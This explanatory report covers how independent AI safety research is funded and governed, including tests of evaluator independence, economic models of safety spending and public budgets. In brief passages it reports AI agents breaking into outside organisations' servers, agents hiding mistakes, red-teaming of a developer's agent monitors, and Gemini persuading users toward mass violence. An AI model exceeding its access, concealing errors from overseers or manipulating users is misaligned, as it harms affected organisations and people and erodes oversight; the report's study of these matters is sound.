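# Independent AI Safety Research: Funding, Access and the Case for Regulation

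## What independent AI safety research is and who pays for it

AI safety research is the study of how artificial intelligence (AI) systems can cause harm and how to prevent it. The field covers accidents, in which a system does something its makers did not intend; misuse, in which someone uses a system for crime or weapons; and the possible loss of human control over systems more capable than humans. Much of this work happens inside frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Independent AI safety research is the work of people and organisations outside those companies.

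The field grew quickly from 2023, when the British and American governments each founded an institute to test advanced models. In 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long computer tasks by themselves) at OpenAI broke into the servers of several outside organisations, and public pressure on AI companies grew. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI both promised that September to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access much like an employee's.

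### What the researchers do

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. In 2025, for instance, government institutes from several countries jointly tested AI agents on tasks including fraud, phishing and impersonation.

Red teaming means trying to make a system fail in order to find its weaknesses. METR is a nonprofit that studies whether developers might lose control of their AI agents. One of its staff members spent three weeks red teaming some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities.

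Interpretability researchers study how models work internally. In CLIP, a system that links images with text, they found a single neuron (one of the network's small computing units) that responds to photographs of people in Spider-Man costumes, drawings of Spider-Man and the word "spider". This kind of work requires access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, which frontier developers usually keep secret.

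An audit is broader than any of these. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as an outside check of a developer's safety and security claims, and of its systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep access to non-public information. Several of the co-authors work for organisations that would carry out such audits. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects that talk of auditing is premature because companies do not make standardised safety claims that a checker could confirm or refute, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. Cotra works at METR but wrote the piece in her own name. If she is right, outsiders are for now more useful inventing tests than carrying out inspections.

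### Where the work happens and where the money comes from

Frontier developers employ their own safety teams, who can work on a model before its public release. University professors and students study AI alongside their teaching. Nonprofits such as METR test models and publish their findings. For-profit companies sell testing, and large firms have begun to enter this market. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists the consultancy Accenture among the company's evaluators, along with METR and the biosecurity group SecureBio.

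Governments also run their own institutes. Britain's AI Security Institute exists to give governments an empirical understanding of how safe AI systems are, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. Its American counterpart, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until the government renamed it in October 2026. NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* says the centre's tasks include testing models for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks under voluntary agreements with developers, and guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. A body can therefore be independent of companies without being neutral. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation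 and Science (2026) has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

Funding for independent AI safety research comes from public, philanthropic and industry sources. Public money comes from taxpayers, through research grants or an institute's budget. Philanthropic money comes from foundations and donors who expect no product or financial return. For example, *Our Funding*, the donor list of Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, includes a $22.7 million grant from the funder Coefficient Giving in October 2026. Industry support comes from frontier AI developers as salaries, contracts, sponsorship or free use of their models.

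These funding sources overlap. People who founded, staffed or invested in AI companies have become donors, and their gifts often pass through a foundation. "Industry-derived money" is a useful term for any money that comes from a frontier developer, or from the wealth of its founders, staff or investors, even when a separate body hands it out.

METR combines several sources of funding, including foundations, individual donors, the UK's AI Security Institute and a little income from a contract with the European AI Office. It has not accepted funding from AI companies, but it makes heavy use of free tokens from them (tokens are the units in which companies meter the use of their models). METR now refuses all gifts from those companies' employees. Its founder, Beth Barnes, once wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that it was open to such gifts if none came from senior staff and they made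 up less than half of its funding.

### Four tests of independence

Independence comes in degrees. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues give one of the more careful definitions in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026). They call an evaluation independent when the evaluators can use their own judgement about methods and meaning, and can publish, without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computers and data. They add that evaluators must be able to repeat their tests and continue their work over time. In practice, four questions are mostly enough to judge independence: who pays, who picks the question, who grants access, and who controls publication.

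The form of funding matters as well as its source. When Adan and colleagues rated twelve African evaluation projects, they treated a philanthropic grant as the evaluator's own resource, because the funder cannot take it back at will during the grant. They gave only partial marks for free credits from a technology company, because the company can withdraw them at any time. By that reasoning, METR's free tokens make it slightly dependent on those who provide them, even though no money changes hands.

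In the 2025 joint test, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks and translated test material into Kiswahili, but Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and there is no record of Kenya running any models. Adan and colleagues distinguish the power to contribute content from the power to set the framework, which includes deciding what counts as harm, which measurements to use and how to interpret the results. A participant can contribute a lot of content without having any say in the framework.

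Researchers' access ranges from typing questions into the public product to inspecting weights, training records and internal documents and interviewing staff. Almost everything beyond the public product needs the developer's consent, which developers give through individually negotiated contracts. Brundage and colleagues note that the public rarely sees the terms. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends settling access rights before a review begins, so that the developer cannot narrow them once the reviewers find something worrying. It also warns that a developer with too much control over the evaluators' notes and records could undermine the review.

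METR's control over what it publishes has varied. Its early pilots on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude took place under nondisclosure agreements (contracts that forbid people to reveal what they learn), and, according to the forum post *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it had found. By October 2026 it was publishing, with conditions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could have blocked their review or redacted any part of it, and that it redacted nothing. The terms for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published about two weeks later, let Anthropic remove non-public information, but they also gave METR the valuable right to tell readers whether Anthropic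 had done so and whether the findings depended on what was missing. A company's power to block a review is a problem even when a published review says it went unused, because readers would not see the reviews that were blocked.

Now take three invented researchers who all want to know whether a new model would help a novice break into a hospital's computers.

| | Company employee | Contractor under a nondisclosure agreement | Professor on a public grant |
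| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who pays? | The company | The company, for one job | Taxpayers |
| Who picks the question? | Her managers | The company, in the contract | She does, within the terms of the grant |
| Who grants access? | The company, and it is deep | The company, until the contract ends | The company, on the same terms as any customer |
| Who controls publication? | The company | The company | She does |

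The employee fails every test, but she may well do the best work of the three. She can try the model with its safeguards switched off and look up what went into its training. But if she finds that the model is dangerous, her employer decides whether anyone else hears about it. The contractor brings an outside perspective and perhaps rarer skills, but he is hardly freer than she is, and he may also want another contract. METR's early pilots were similar to his work in access and publication, but not in pay.

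The professor does well on everything except access. She can publish whatever she likes about the product on sale, but she cannot examine the version the company uses internally. If her tests break the terms of service, the company may close her account or threaten to sue. These risks have led to calls for a safe harbor, a promise or law that protects researchers who follow set rules from lawsuits and bans over good-faith testing. Across the table, the more independent people generally have less access, and much of the policy debate is about how to give one person both independence and access.

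### Kinds of regulation

Governments have several tools, and a single law may combine them.

- Disclosure duties require a developer to publish, or give to a regulator, information about its models and safety practices.
- Incident reporting requires it to notify the authorities when something goes seriously wrong; under the European Union's code of practice, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories have two days if the incident affects critical infrastructure.
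- A mandatory audit law obliges a developer to submit to an outside check, as Illinois will do from 2028.
- Approval before release means that a developer may not put a model on the market until a public body agrees.
- Liability makes a developer pay for harm its models cause, after the event, usually through the courts.

Only the audit requirement involves outsiders by definition. The other requirements can help outsiders indirectly, for instance by making documents public that a professor could never have obtained by asking.

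### What people disagree about

One dispute is whether independent researchers need more money. The standard economic argument for more funding is that safety knowledge is in large part a public good. Everyone can use it once it exists, so no single buyer has reason to pay its full worth. The harm from an unsafe model is also partly an externality, meaning that it falls on people who took no part in the decision to build the model, so a company that considers only its own losses will spend too little on prevention. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* draws on the history of Germany's TÜV inspection bodies and urges the creation of similar institutions before the first disaster. But a grant does not secure access to a company, and if access or skilled staff are the real shortage, extra money will achieve less than its advocates hope. A shortage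 of staff can be hard to distinguish from a shortage of money. Barnes says that fundraising limits METR's recruiting because AI companies pay so much, though she says so in an appeal for donations. Economic models can inform how much society ought to spend, and spending records show how much it does spend, but neither can establish by itself what the next grant would achieve.

People also disagree about whether industry money compromises the researchers who take it. The concern is greatest under an auditee-pays arrangement, in which a company chooses and pays its own auditor. Kalkar and colleagues point to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that did not get a top rating from one agency could go to another, and the ratings stopped reflecting the risk. Sponsored research is a milder case. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert wrote *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party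 Access to Frontier AI* (2026) for a British think tank with support from Google, which builds frontier models. The paper carries a disclaimer that its views are not necessarily Google's, but readers cannot tell whether it would have been different without the funding. Finding out whether funding has an effect requires field experiments that change who chooses and pays an auditor, or studies that compare sponsored and unsponsored research on the same subject. Most such evidence comes from industries other than AI. The evidence on AI is mainly case reports, which can show that a conflict of interest exists but seldom how much it matters.

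The remaining dispute is whether the law must compel companies to admit outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, holds that developers may bring in outside assessors when, and in as much depth as, they are most likely to produce useful results, which leaves the choice with the developers. Kalkar and colleagues reply that independent evaluation then relies on the goodwill of a few companies. Both sides can cite the agreements that OpenAI signed with four outside assessors in November 2026, which no law required. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but argued that they fell short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, supports draft European rules that would go much further and give regulators access to model weights and to everything that a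 developer's own employees can reach.

Compulsion also risks regulatory capture, in which an industry bends the rules or the regulators toward its own interests. Kalkar and colleagues think a badly designed audit mandate would be vulnerable to this. The relevant evidence is the companies' written rules for researchers, their record of keeping voluntary promises, case reports of what outsiders have found, and the text of the laws. Surveys can show whether the public would support compulsion, but not whether it would work.

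## Economic models of how much to spend on AI safety

AI companies have commercial reasons to make their products safe, because accidents lose them customers and bring lawsuits. But they may still spend too little on safety. Besides the public-good and externality problems, their spending could be held down by the race between companies and by buyers' difficulty in telling a safe model from an unsafe one.

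### Why companies may spend too little

The economist Kenneth Arrow made the public-good argument about inventions in 1962. *Position* (2025), which proposes requiring frontier developers to release small versions of their models for anyone to study, applies his argument to safety research. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds that exploratory safety research has high upfront costs and benefits that spill over to others. Those two features are the usual justification for public research grants.

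Suppose five companies sell AI agents. A method for catching agents that hide their mistakes would cost $10 million to develop and, once published, would save each company $4 million in accidents. A company that paid for it alone would lose $6 million, so none does, although together the five would save $20 million. They could split the cost equally and each gain $2 million. But any three could also fund it and still profit, each paying about $3.3 million to save $4 million. Each company therefore has a reason to withhold its share and hope that three others pay.

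Suppose the same accidents also cost members of the public $30 million. The method would be worth developing at any price up to $50 million, but the companies would pay at most $20 million for it, even if they cooperated fully. The public's $30 million loss is the externality, and a joint venture between the companies would not remove it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of AI systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent, where the victims bear the psychological and social harm.

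Buyers can reward a safer company by paying more, but only if they know which company is safer. A hospital comparing two models sees two similar demonstrations and two prices. If it cannot tell which developer spent an extra $5 million on testing, it will pick the cheaper model, and the careful developer will not recover the money.

The market may work better for everyday errors. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. When the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers. An agency with fewer errors has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals, so the agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise their combined profit. But the supplier may spend too little, because its fees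 capture only part of what its safety work is worth to the agencies.

Tsoy's model covers errors that become rarer as developers add training data, but not catastrophes. The case for intervention is therefore stronger for rare, very large harms, which buyers cannot learn about from experience. It is also stronger for companies that build models than for businesses that deploy them.

### A model of a safety race

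In a race, safety takes time as well as money. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple model of this with the following assumptions.

- There are n teams. Each team's capability, c, is a random number between 0 and µ.
- Each team chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI.
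- The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s.
- Success is worth 1 to the winner and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. At e = 1, a team thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win, so the cut brings a gain of ε × s × e/µ. The cut also has a cost. In the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway, it has added ε to the chance of disaster, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

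s = µ / (e × n)

or at complete safety if that number is above 1. With µ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 0.2, and the chance is 80%. If enmity falls by half, the risk drops to 60% with five teams and to zero with two.

The teams in this model already know how to be safe but skimp on safety anyway, so a new safety technique doesn't help if it slows them down as much as the old ones did. Research can still help by reducing how much safety slows teams down. Halving the slowdown from full safety would have the same effect as doubling µ, and would lower the risk with five teams from 80% to 60%.

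Competition is also dangerous in more recent models. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that each divide a stock of resources between speed and safety. They find that splitting the industry into more firms shifts resources toward speed. Firms may even keep racing when they expect the prize to do them more harm than good, because staying out would not protect them from a catastrophe.

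*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between three AI companies, using illustrative numbers. At full speed, the companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A shared limit on the computing power they put into capability research would stretch this to 69 months. Gan takes the 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and this figure is a judgement rather than an estimate from data. Requiring every company to put 25% of its computing power into safety, instead of 5%, lowers that chance to 54%, while the shared limit lowers it to 4%. If the model is even roughly right, the speed of development matters far more than the share of computing power put into safety.

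Research looks more useful in the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). Two firms choose how fast to advance while a safety threshold, such as the state of research on controlling AI, rises at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible when the leading firm is above the threshold. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer stable, and the leader has reason to pause and let safety catch up. At intermediate levels of danger, either pattern can last. Faster safety progress makes restraint easier to sustain, though racing can persist even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can. Neither firm pays for the safety progress, so this is the closest of these models to a world where someone else funds the research. But safety progress is free in the model, so the model cannot show how much to spend on it.

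The models differ on whether outside testers would help by publishing how capable each company's systems are. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the risk with two fully hostile teams rises from 50% to 67% once the teams know their own capabilities. Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy makes restraint harder, because a firm can build a hidden lead before its rival responds. The results probably differ because the teams in Armstrong's model choose once and cannot react to each other, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can slow down when they see a rival do so. Real companies watch one another all the time, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is probably the better guide on this point.

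### Jones's estimate

None of these models gives a sum of money, but in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) tries to supply one. Jones assumes that companies will develop advanced AI and asks how much it is worth paying to lower the chance that it kills everyone.

He begins with Covid-19. The United States gave up nearly 4% of its gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything a country produces in a year) in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of those at risk. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large, so a similar sacrifice might be reasonable.

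The next step is to put a price on the risk. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules, so they will in effect accept a rule that costs each person $100 if it saves one life in every 100,000. On the same scale, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000 per person. That is more than a year's GDP per person, around $85,000. Spread over two decades, it is $5,000 a year, or a little under 6% of GDP per person, which Jones rounds to 5%.

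This 5% is the most that it would be worth paying to remove the whole risk. The best amount to spend also depends on how much risk the money removes, so Jones builds a model in which each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before. People in the model care only about themselves and place no value on future generations. The model uses these numbers:

| | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
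| --- | --- | --- |
| Extinction risk with no spending | 1% | 0 to 2% |
| Share of that risk that spending could ever remove | 50% | 0 to 100% |
| Share of the removable risk that one full year's GDP would remove | 50% | 0 to 99% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |
| Years until the risk arrives | 10 | 5 to 20 |

Sometimes the best amount is nothing. Jones shows that this happens, approximately, when

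ξ × T × WTP < 1

Here ξ is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, and T is the number of years until the risk arrives. WTP (willingness to pay) is the value of the lives that the removable risk puts in danger, measured in years of GDP. In the baseline, the risk arrives in ten years, when a 40-year-old will have 30 years left, so Jones lowers the value of the remaining life to $7.5 million. After discounting, that is about 120 times what an average person consumes in a year. Multiplying by the 1% risk and the 50% of it that spending could remove gives a WTP of 0.6. The left side of the condition is then 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so spending is worthwhile. If the risk were 0.1%, the left side would be 0.3 and the best amount to spend would be zero.

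At the baseline values, optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Halving the initial risk lowers optimal spending to 8.3%. If spending could remove only a fifth of the risk, the optimum would be 5.9%. Counting the welfare of one future generation, as large as the present population, raises optimal spending to 29.5%.

Since nobody knows the right values, Jones also ran 10 million simulations, choosing each value at random from its range. He then repeated the simulations with one future generation included, and again with a higher maximum risk.

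| | Average best spending (share of GDP a year) | Runs where the best spending was zero | Runs where it was at least 1% of GDP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main case | 8.1% | 33.1% | 65.1% |
| One future generation counts | 18.4% | 15.0% | 84.2% |
| Risk between 0 and 10% | 20.7% | 12.8% | 86.5% |

### Does the estimate hold up?

The baseline result is hard to square with Jones's own figures. Spending 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years costs about 1.6 years' GDP. Eliminating all the removable risk would be worth only 0.6 years' GDP, and the spending eliminates two-thirds of it, a benefit of about 0.4 years' GDP.

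The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. The formula measures the value of a life in years of consumption but spending in ten-year periods, so it counts the benefit of ten years of spending but only one year of the cost. Counting all ten years of cost removes T from the condition, which becomes ξ × WTP < 1. At the baseline, the left side is then 0.3, or about 0.4 without Jones's approximations, so the best spending is zero. Most runs in the main set of simulations would also give zero. The simpler $100,000 calculation does not have this problem, but it gives only an upper limit.

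With the full cost included, spending becomes worthwhile once the ten-year risk passes roughly 2.4%. A 5% risk would justify spending 8.3% of GDP a year, and a 10% risk would justify 15.8%. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, although the questions did not ask specifically about the next ten years. Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, warns that such answers are sensitive to framing and overconfidence, and quotes critics who think the survey was written from the viewpoint of people already worried about extinction. The case for very large spending therefore depends on a risk well above Jones's "conservative" 1%, and the evidence for a risk that high is mostly expert opinion.

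The value assigned to a life matters just as much. *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier, 2025) examines US spending on protection from asteroids, which could also kill everyone. It estimates that about $3 billion of spending lowered the chance of losing the American population over ten years by 1.2 in 100,000. Dividing the cost by the expected number of lives saved gives about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of Jones's $7.5 million. With that value in the corrected formula, the break-even risk from AI would rise to about 24%. But the amount a government spends on asteroid protection may not be the amount it should spend. Chevalier suggests that voters find small probabilities hard to judge and that countries leave the job to one another.

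The weakest input to these models is the effectiveness of safety spending. Jones's shortcut multiplies effectiveness, the size of the risk and the value of a life. His March 2025 paper used 0.01 for effectiveness and 1% for risk, while his slides from that July used 0.1 and 0.1%. The changes cancelled out, so the answer was 1.8% of GDP both times. The same slides list the evidence on effectiveness as an open question. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find that even at a risk of about 1%, society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption each year to avoid extinction. They call the present underinvestment in safety research "colossal", since the world spends almost none of its income on it. However, a high willingness to pay for safety does not show that anyone knows how to achieve it.

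Jones's "mitigation" also covers much more than research, since it includes anything that costs money and lowers the risk. The 4% of GDP in his Covid-19 comparison, for example, was economic activity that people gave up. According to Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, 1% of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year. That would pay for nearly 14,000 grants the size of the one Epoch AI received in October 2026, and there are far too few safety researchers to use them. Lashkari points out that all American investment in AI came to about 1% of GDP, and that most proposals for reducing the risk would affect AI development itself. In practice, much of Jones's budget might be income that society gives up by developing AI more slowly.

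In *i think we will be ok*, another economist, Gans, goes further and says that slowing AI sharply is the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligence. He doesn't expect this slowdown to happen because AI is too valuable. His claim that there is no other known way is too pessimistic about research. In three weeks, a METR staff member found weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring of its agents, and a company can fix weaknesses it knows about. Still, nobody has measured how much such fixes lower the chance of extinction, which is an input to Jones's formula.

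Some safety research may also speed up the development of more capable models. Training a model on human ratings, for example, makes it less likely to produce harmful answers, but also makes it more useful and easier to sell. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, a project lowers the danger only if it raises the safety threshold by more than it raises the capability frontier. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), a companion to Gan's race paper, finds that a regulator can fix a company's safety share in advance with little loss, even without knowing how well safety research works, unless safety work also advances capabilities. Funders therefore cannot treat all projects labeled as safety research as equally effective at reducing the danger.

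### More money, public money and outside researchers

People often use these models to argue for public grants to independent researchers. This argument combines three separate conclusions: society should spend more on safety, taxpayers should provide the money, and people outside the AI companies should do the work.

Society should spend more on AI safety only if the risk is large enough, spending reduces it at a reasonable price, and the current budget is below the best level. This does not depend on who pays. In an example from Gan that involves neither taxpayers nor outsiders, a regulator makes a company move computing power from its customers to its own safety research early in the period of rapid progress. Customers lose 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during that period. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk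 is lower.

The case for public money also assumes that the companies will not pay for worthwhile research and that making them pay would work less well. The five companies in the earlier example could form a joint venture and spend up to $20 million. A law that made them liable for the public's losses would raise that to $50 million. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes a similar approach, in which AI companies would have to join a jointly owned mutual insurer that would fund safety research for all of them. Jones raises the possibility of taxing the chips that run AI and spending the revenue on safety research. The government would then choose the projects, but the industry would bear at least part of the cost.

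The case for public money is strongest for the worst disasters, where liability works poorly because a company cannot pay out more than it owns and may not exist afterwards. *Longtermism's Limited Role*, by Shulman and Thornley, argues that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more government spending on preventing catastrophes, without giving special weight to people in the distant future. But governments have the same problem as the five companies. Chevalier notes that if one country pays to prevent extinction, every other country benefits, so each has a reason to wait. A national research budget could therefore be too small even if the government served its own citizens perfectly.

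The case for paying researchers outside the companies depends on an assumption about who does the research, and none of these models includes one. Jones's model has a single representative person who spends money and becomes safer, while the race models contain only competing developers. Under these models, public money could just as well go to a company's own safety team. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports that, in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving developers more resources can improve safety when there are few of them. The model also supports a public AI project that puts safety ahead of speed, but such a project would build AI rather than check systems built by others.

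The better arguments for outsiders come from the market failures. If buyers cannot judge safety for themselves, they can learn more from someone with no stake in the sale than from a company's assurances about its own product. Outsiders also have more reason to publish, so all five companies can use findings that one of them might have kept to itself. But these benefits depend on outsiders having enough access and skill to find anything. Suppose that $10 million pays for ten useful findings inside a company, which publishes three, or for five findings outside, all of them published. The company learns more from its own team, but its rivals and the public learn more from the outsiders. If poor access cut the outsiders' findings to two, funding the company's team would be better for everyone, unless the seven findings it kept back were the ones the public most needed to see.

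## How much money reaches researchers outside AI companies

Donors gave about $9 million to AI safety work in 2017, according to *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. In 2025 one funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), gave over $400 million, and it plans to give over $1 billion in 2026. Coefficient gets most of its money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The guide discloses that Coefficient is also the main funder of 80,000 Hours.

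Funding has clearly grown fast, but the figures count different things.

| Year | Amount | What it counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 | About $9 million | All AI safety spending |
| 2019 | About $40 million | Spending by the effective altruism movement |
| 2020 | $10 million to $50 million | All spending on reducing AI risk |
| 2024 | $168 million | Coefficient's commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding |
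| 2025 | $351 million | The same |
| 2025 | Over $400 million | Coefficient's AI safety giving, by a broader count |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion | Coefficient's plan for the year |

*An overview of the AI safety funding situation* gives the three early estimates. The 2019 estimate relies on Open Philanthropy's grants database. The 2020 range is from the philosopher Toby Ord, and its width suggests that people knew little about the total.

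The lower figure for 2025 comes from Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* and covers technical research, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people). Coefficient gave the higher figure to 80,000 Hours privately, and it probably includes policy work as well.

Grant commitments can also cover several years of spending. Coefficient's grantmakers recently recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control. The $22.7 million grant on Epoch AI's donor list is about a third of the $68 million, so it is probably the first year's instalment, in which case adding the two figures would count the same money twice.

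80,000 Hours puts all philanthropic funding for AI safety, up to mid-2026, at under $5 billion. This is an upper limit inferred from Coefficient's giving, not a sum of individual grants. Coefficient had given over $6 billion to all its causes, and less than half of that went to AI safety, so roughly $3 billion at most. An outside estimate put Coefficient's share of the field's funding at well over half through 2024. If the share were 60%, $3 billion from Coefficient would imply a total of $5 billion. The true total may be much lower, since Coefficient's published commitments for 2024 and 2025 add up to only $519 million.

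### What large grants buy

Coefficient's largest AI safety grant is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving. According to Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is the base grant, and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs. Resolution works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. It combines mathematical theory with experiments and uses AI models to do part of the reasoning. If Resolution cannot solve the problem, it hopes to find out what makes alignment hard.

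The grant pays for salaries and computing. Resolution offers salaries well above those at nonprofits and universities, though it won't match the company shares that frontier developers give their staff. Its computing budget covers tokens for AI models and chips for small and medium-sized experiments, but not large training runs, so even $160 million does not let an outside group build its own frontier model to study. Some of the grant will probably go back to frontier developers as payment for tokens.

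FAR.AI, a nonprofit founded in 2022, raised over $30 million in commitments during 2025. According to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), it plans to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year, support at least 20 fellows annually, and hold three alignment workshops a year instead of two. It will also start a team to develop methods for verifying developers' safety claims. Cotra called talk of auditing premature because such methods were lacking, so this team may matter more than its size suggests.

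### Public budgets

Britain's science ministry, DSIT (2025), budgeted £66 million for the AI Security Institute in 2025/26 and planned £60 million a year after that until 2029/30, which it described as enough to maintain current operations. In October 2026 the government added £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). If spread evenly over the three years from 2027/28, the extra money would raise the institute's annual budget to £100 million.

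Britain also funds safety research through the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), whose Safeguarded AI programme looks for mathematical guarantees about how AI systems behave. ARIA's budget for 2026/27 is £220 million, but this covers its programmes in every field, so it is a poor guide to how much the agency spends on AI safety.

The American institute, formerly called CAISI, is much smaller. Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, as in each of the two previous years, according to the news site FedScoop. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts its working budget at about $15 million, because a government technology fund had lent it another $10 million over two years. The White House has asked Congress for $27 million for 2027. A House committee backed a bill that would authorise $20 million a year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center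 measure advanced by House Science* (2026), but an authorisation only sets an amount that Congress may later provide.

Every estimate of what CAISI needs exceeds its current funding. IFP costed each task the government has given CAISI and arrived at $26 million a year for a minimal version and $84 million for a full one. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an enlarged centre costing $67 million to $155 million a year, plus $155 million to $275 million to set up. Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman who sponsored the House bill, proposed an amendment raising CAISI's authorisation to $100 million a year, then withdrew it and admitted that nobody could yet know the right amount.

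IFP also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it matched Britain's institute as a share of the total government budget. This looks too high. British public spending is roughly £1.3 trillion a year and US federal spending is roughly $7 trillion, so the institute's £66 million scales up to about $350 million. CAISI's working budget is still less than a twentieth of the lower figure.

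A bigger institute would not necessarily mean much more money for independent researchers. Under IFP's formula, only about $7 million of the $84 million would go to outsiders through contracts and grants. University researchers would be more likely to apply to the National Science Foundation (NSF), but it is hard to tell how much of the NSF's money goes to AI safety. The NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) lists artificial intelligence and "Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace" among its agency-wide investments but does not list AI safety separately.

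Canada's 2024 federal budget set aside C$50 million over five years for an AI safety institute. In August 2026, the European Union's AI Office gained the power to enforce rules on the most capable models, but it relies on outside groups for some of its testing. Philanthropists pay for part of that work.

### Why philanthropists pay for regulators' tests

Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, made five grants worth about $1.2 million in the first half of 2026. It explains its reasons in *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026). The British, American and European bodies all have small teams and need outside expertise even for their basic work. The AI Office's new powers also had a fixed start date, whether or not it had tests ready.

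Two of the grants, $500,000 to FAR.AI and $200,000 to Apart Research, went to groups developing tests of manipulation for the AI Office. FAR.AI had found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, although it refused when someone asked for the same thing directly. Google then built its own tests and cut the rate at which Gemini complied on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. Another $63,000 went to the EvalEval Coalition, which developed a common format for recording test results. The same model can get different scores on the same test under different conditions, so regulators cannot compare results unless testers record those conditions. CAISI has adopted the format.

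A small grant to develop a test can have a large effect, because a regulator with legal powers may use the test on every large developer. But the donor also influences what the regulator can measure. Founders Pledge chose manipulation partly because Google was the only major developer whose safety framework formally tracked it. That is a sensible reason, but a public body would normally make this choice rather than a private donor.

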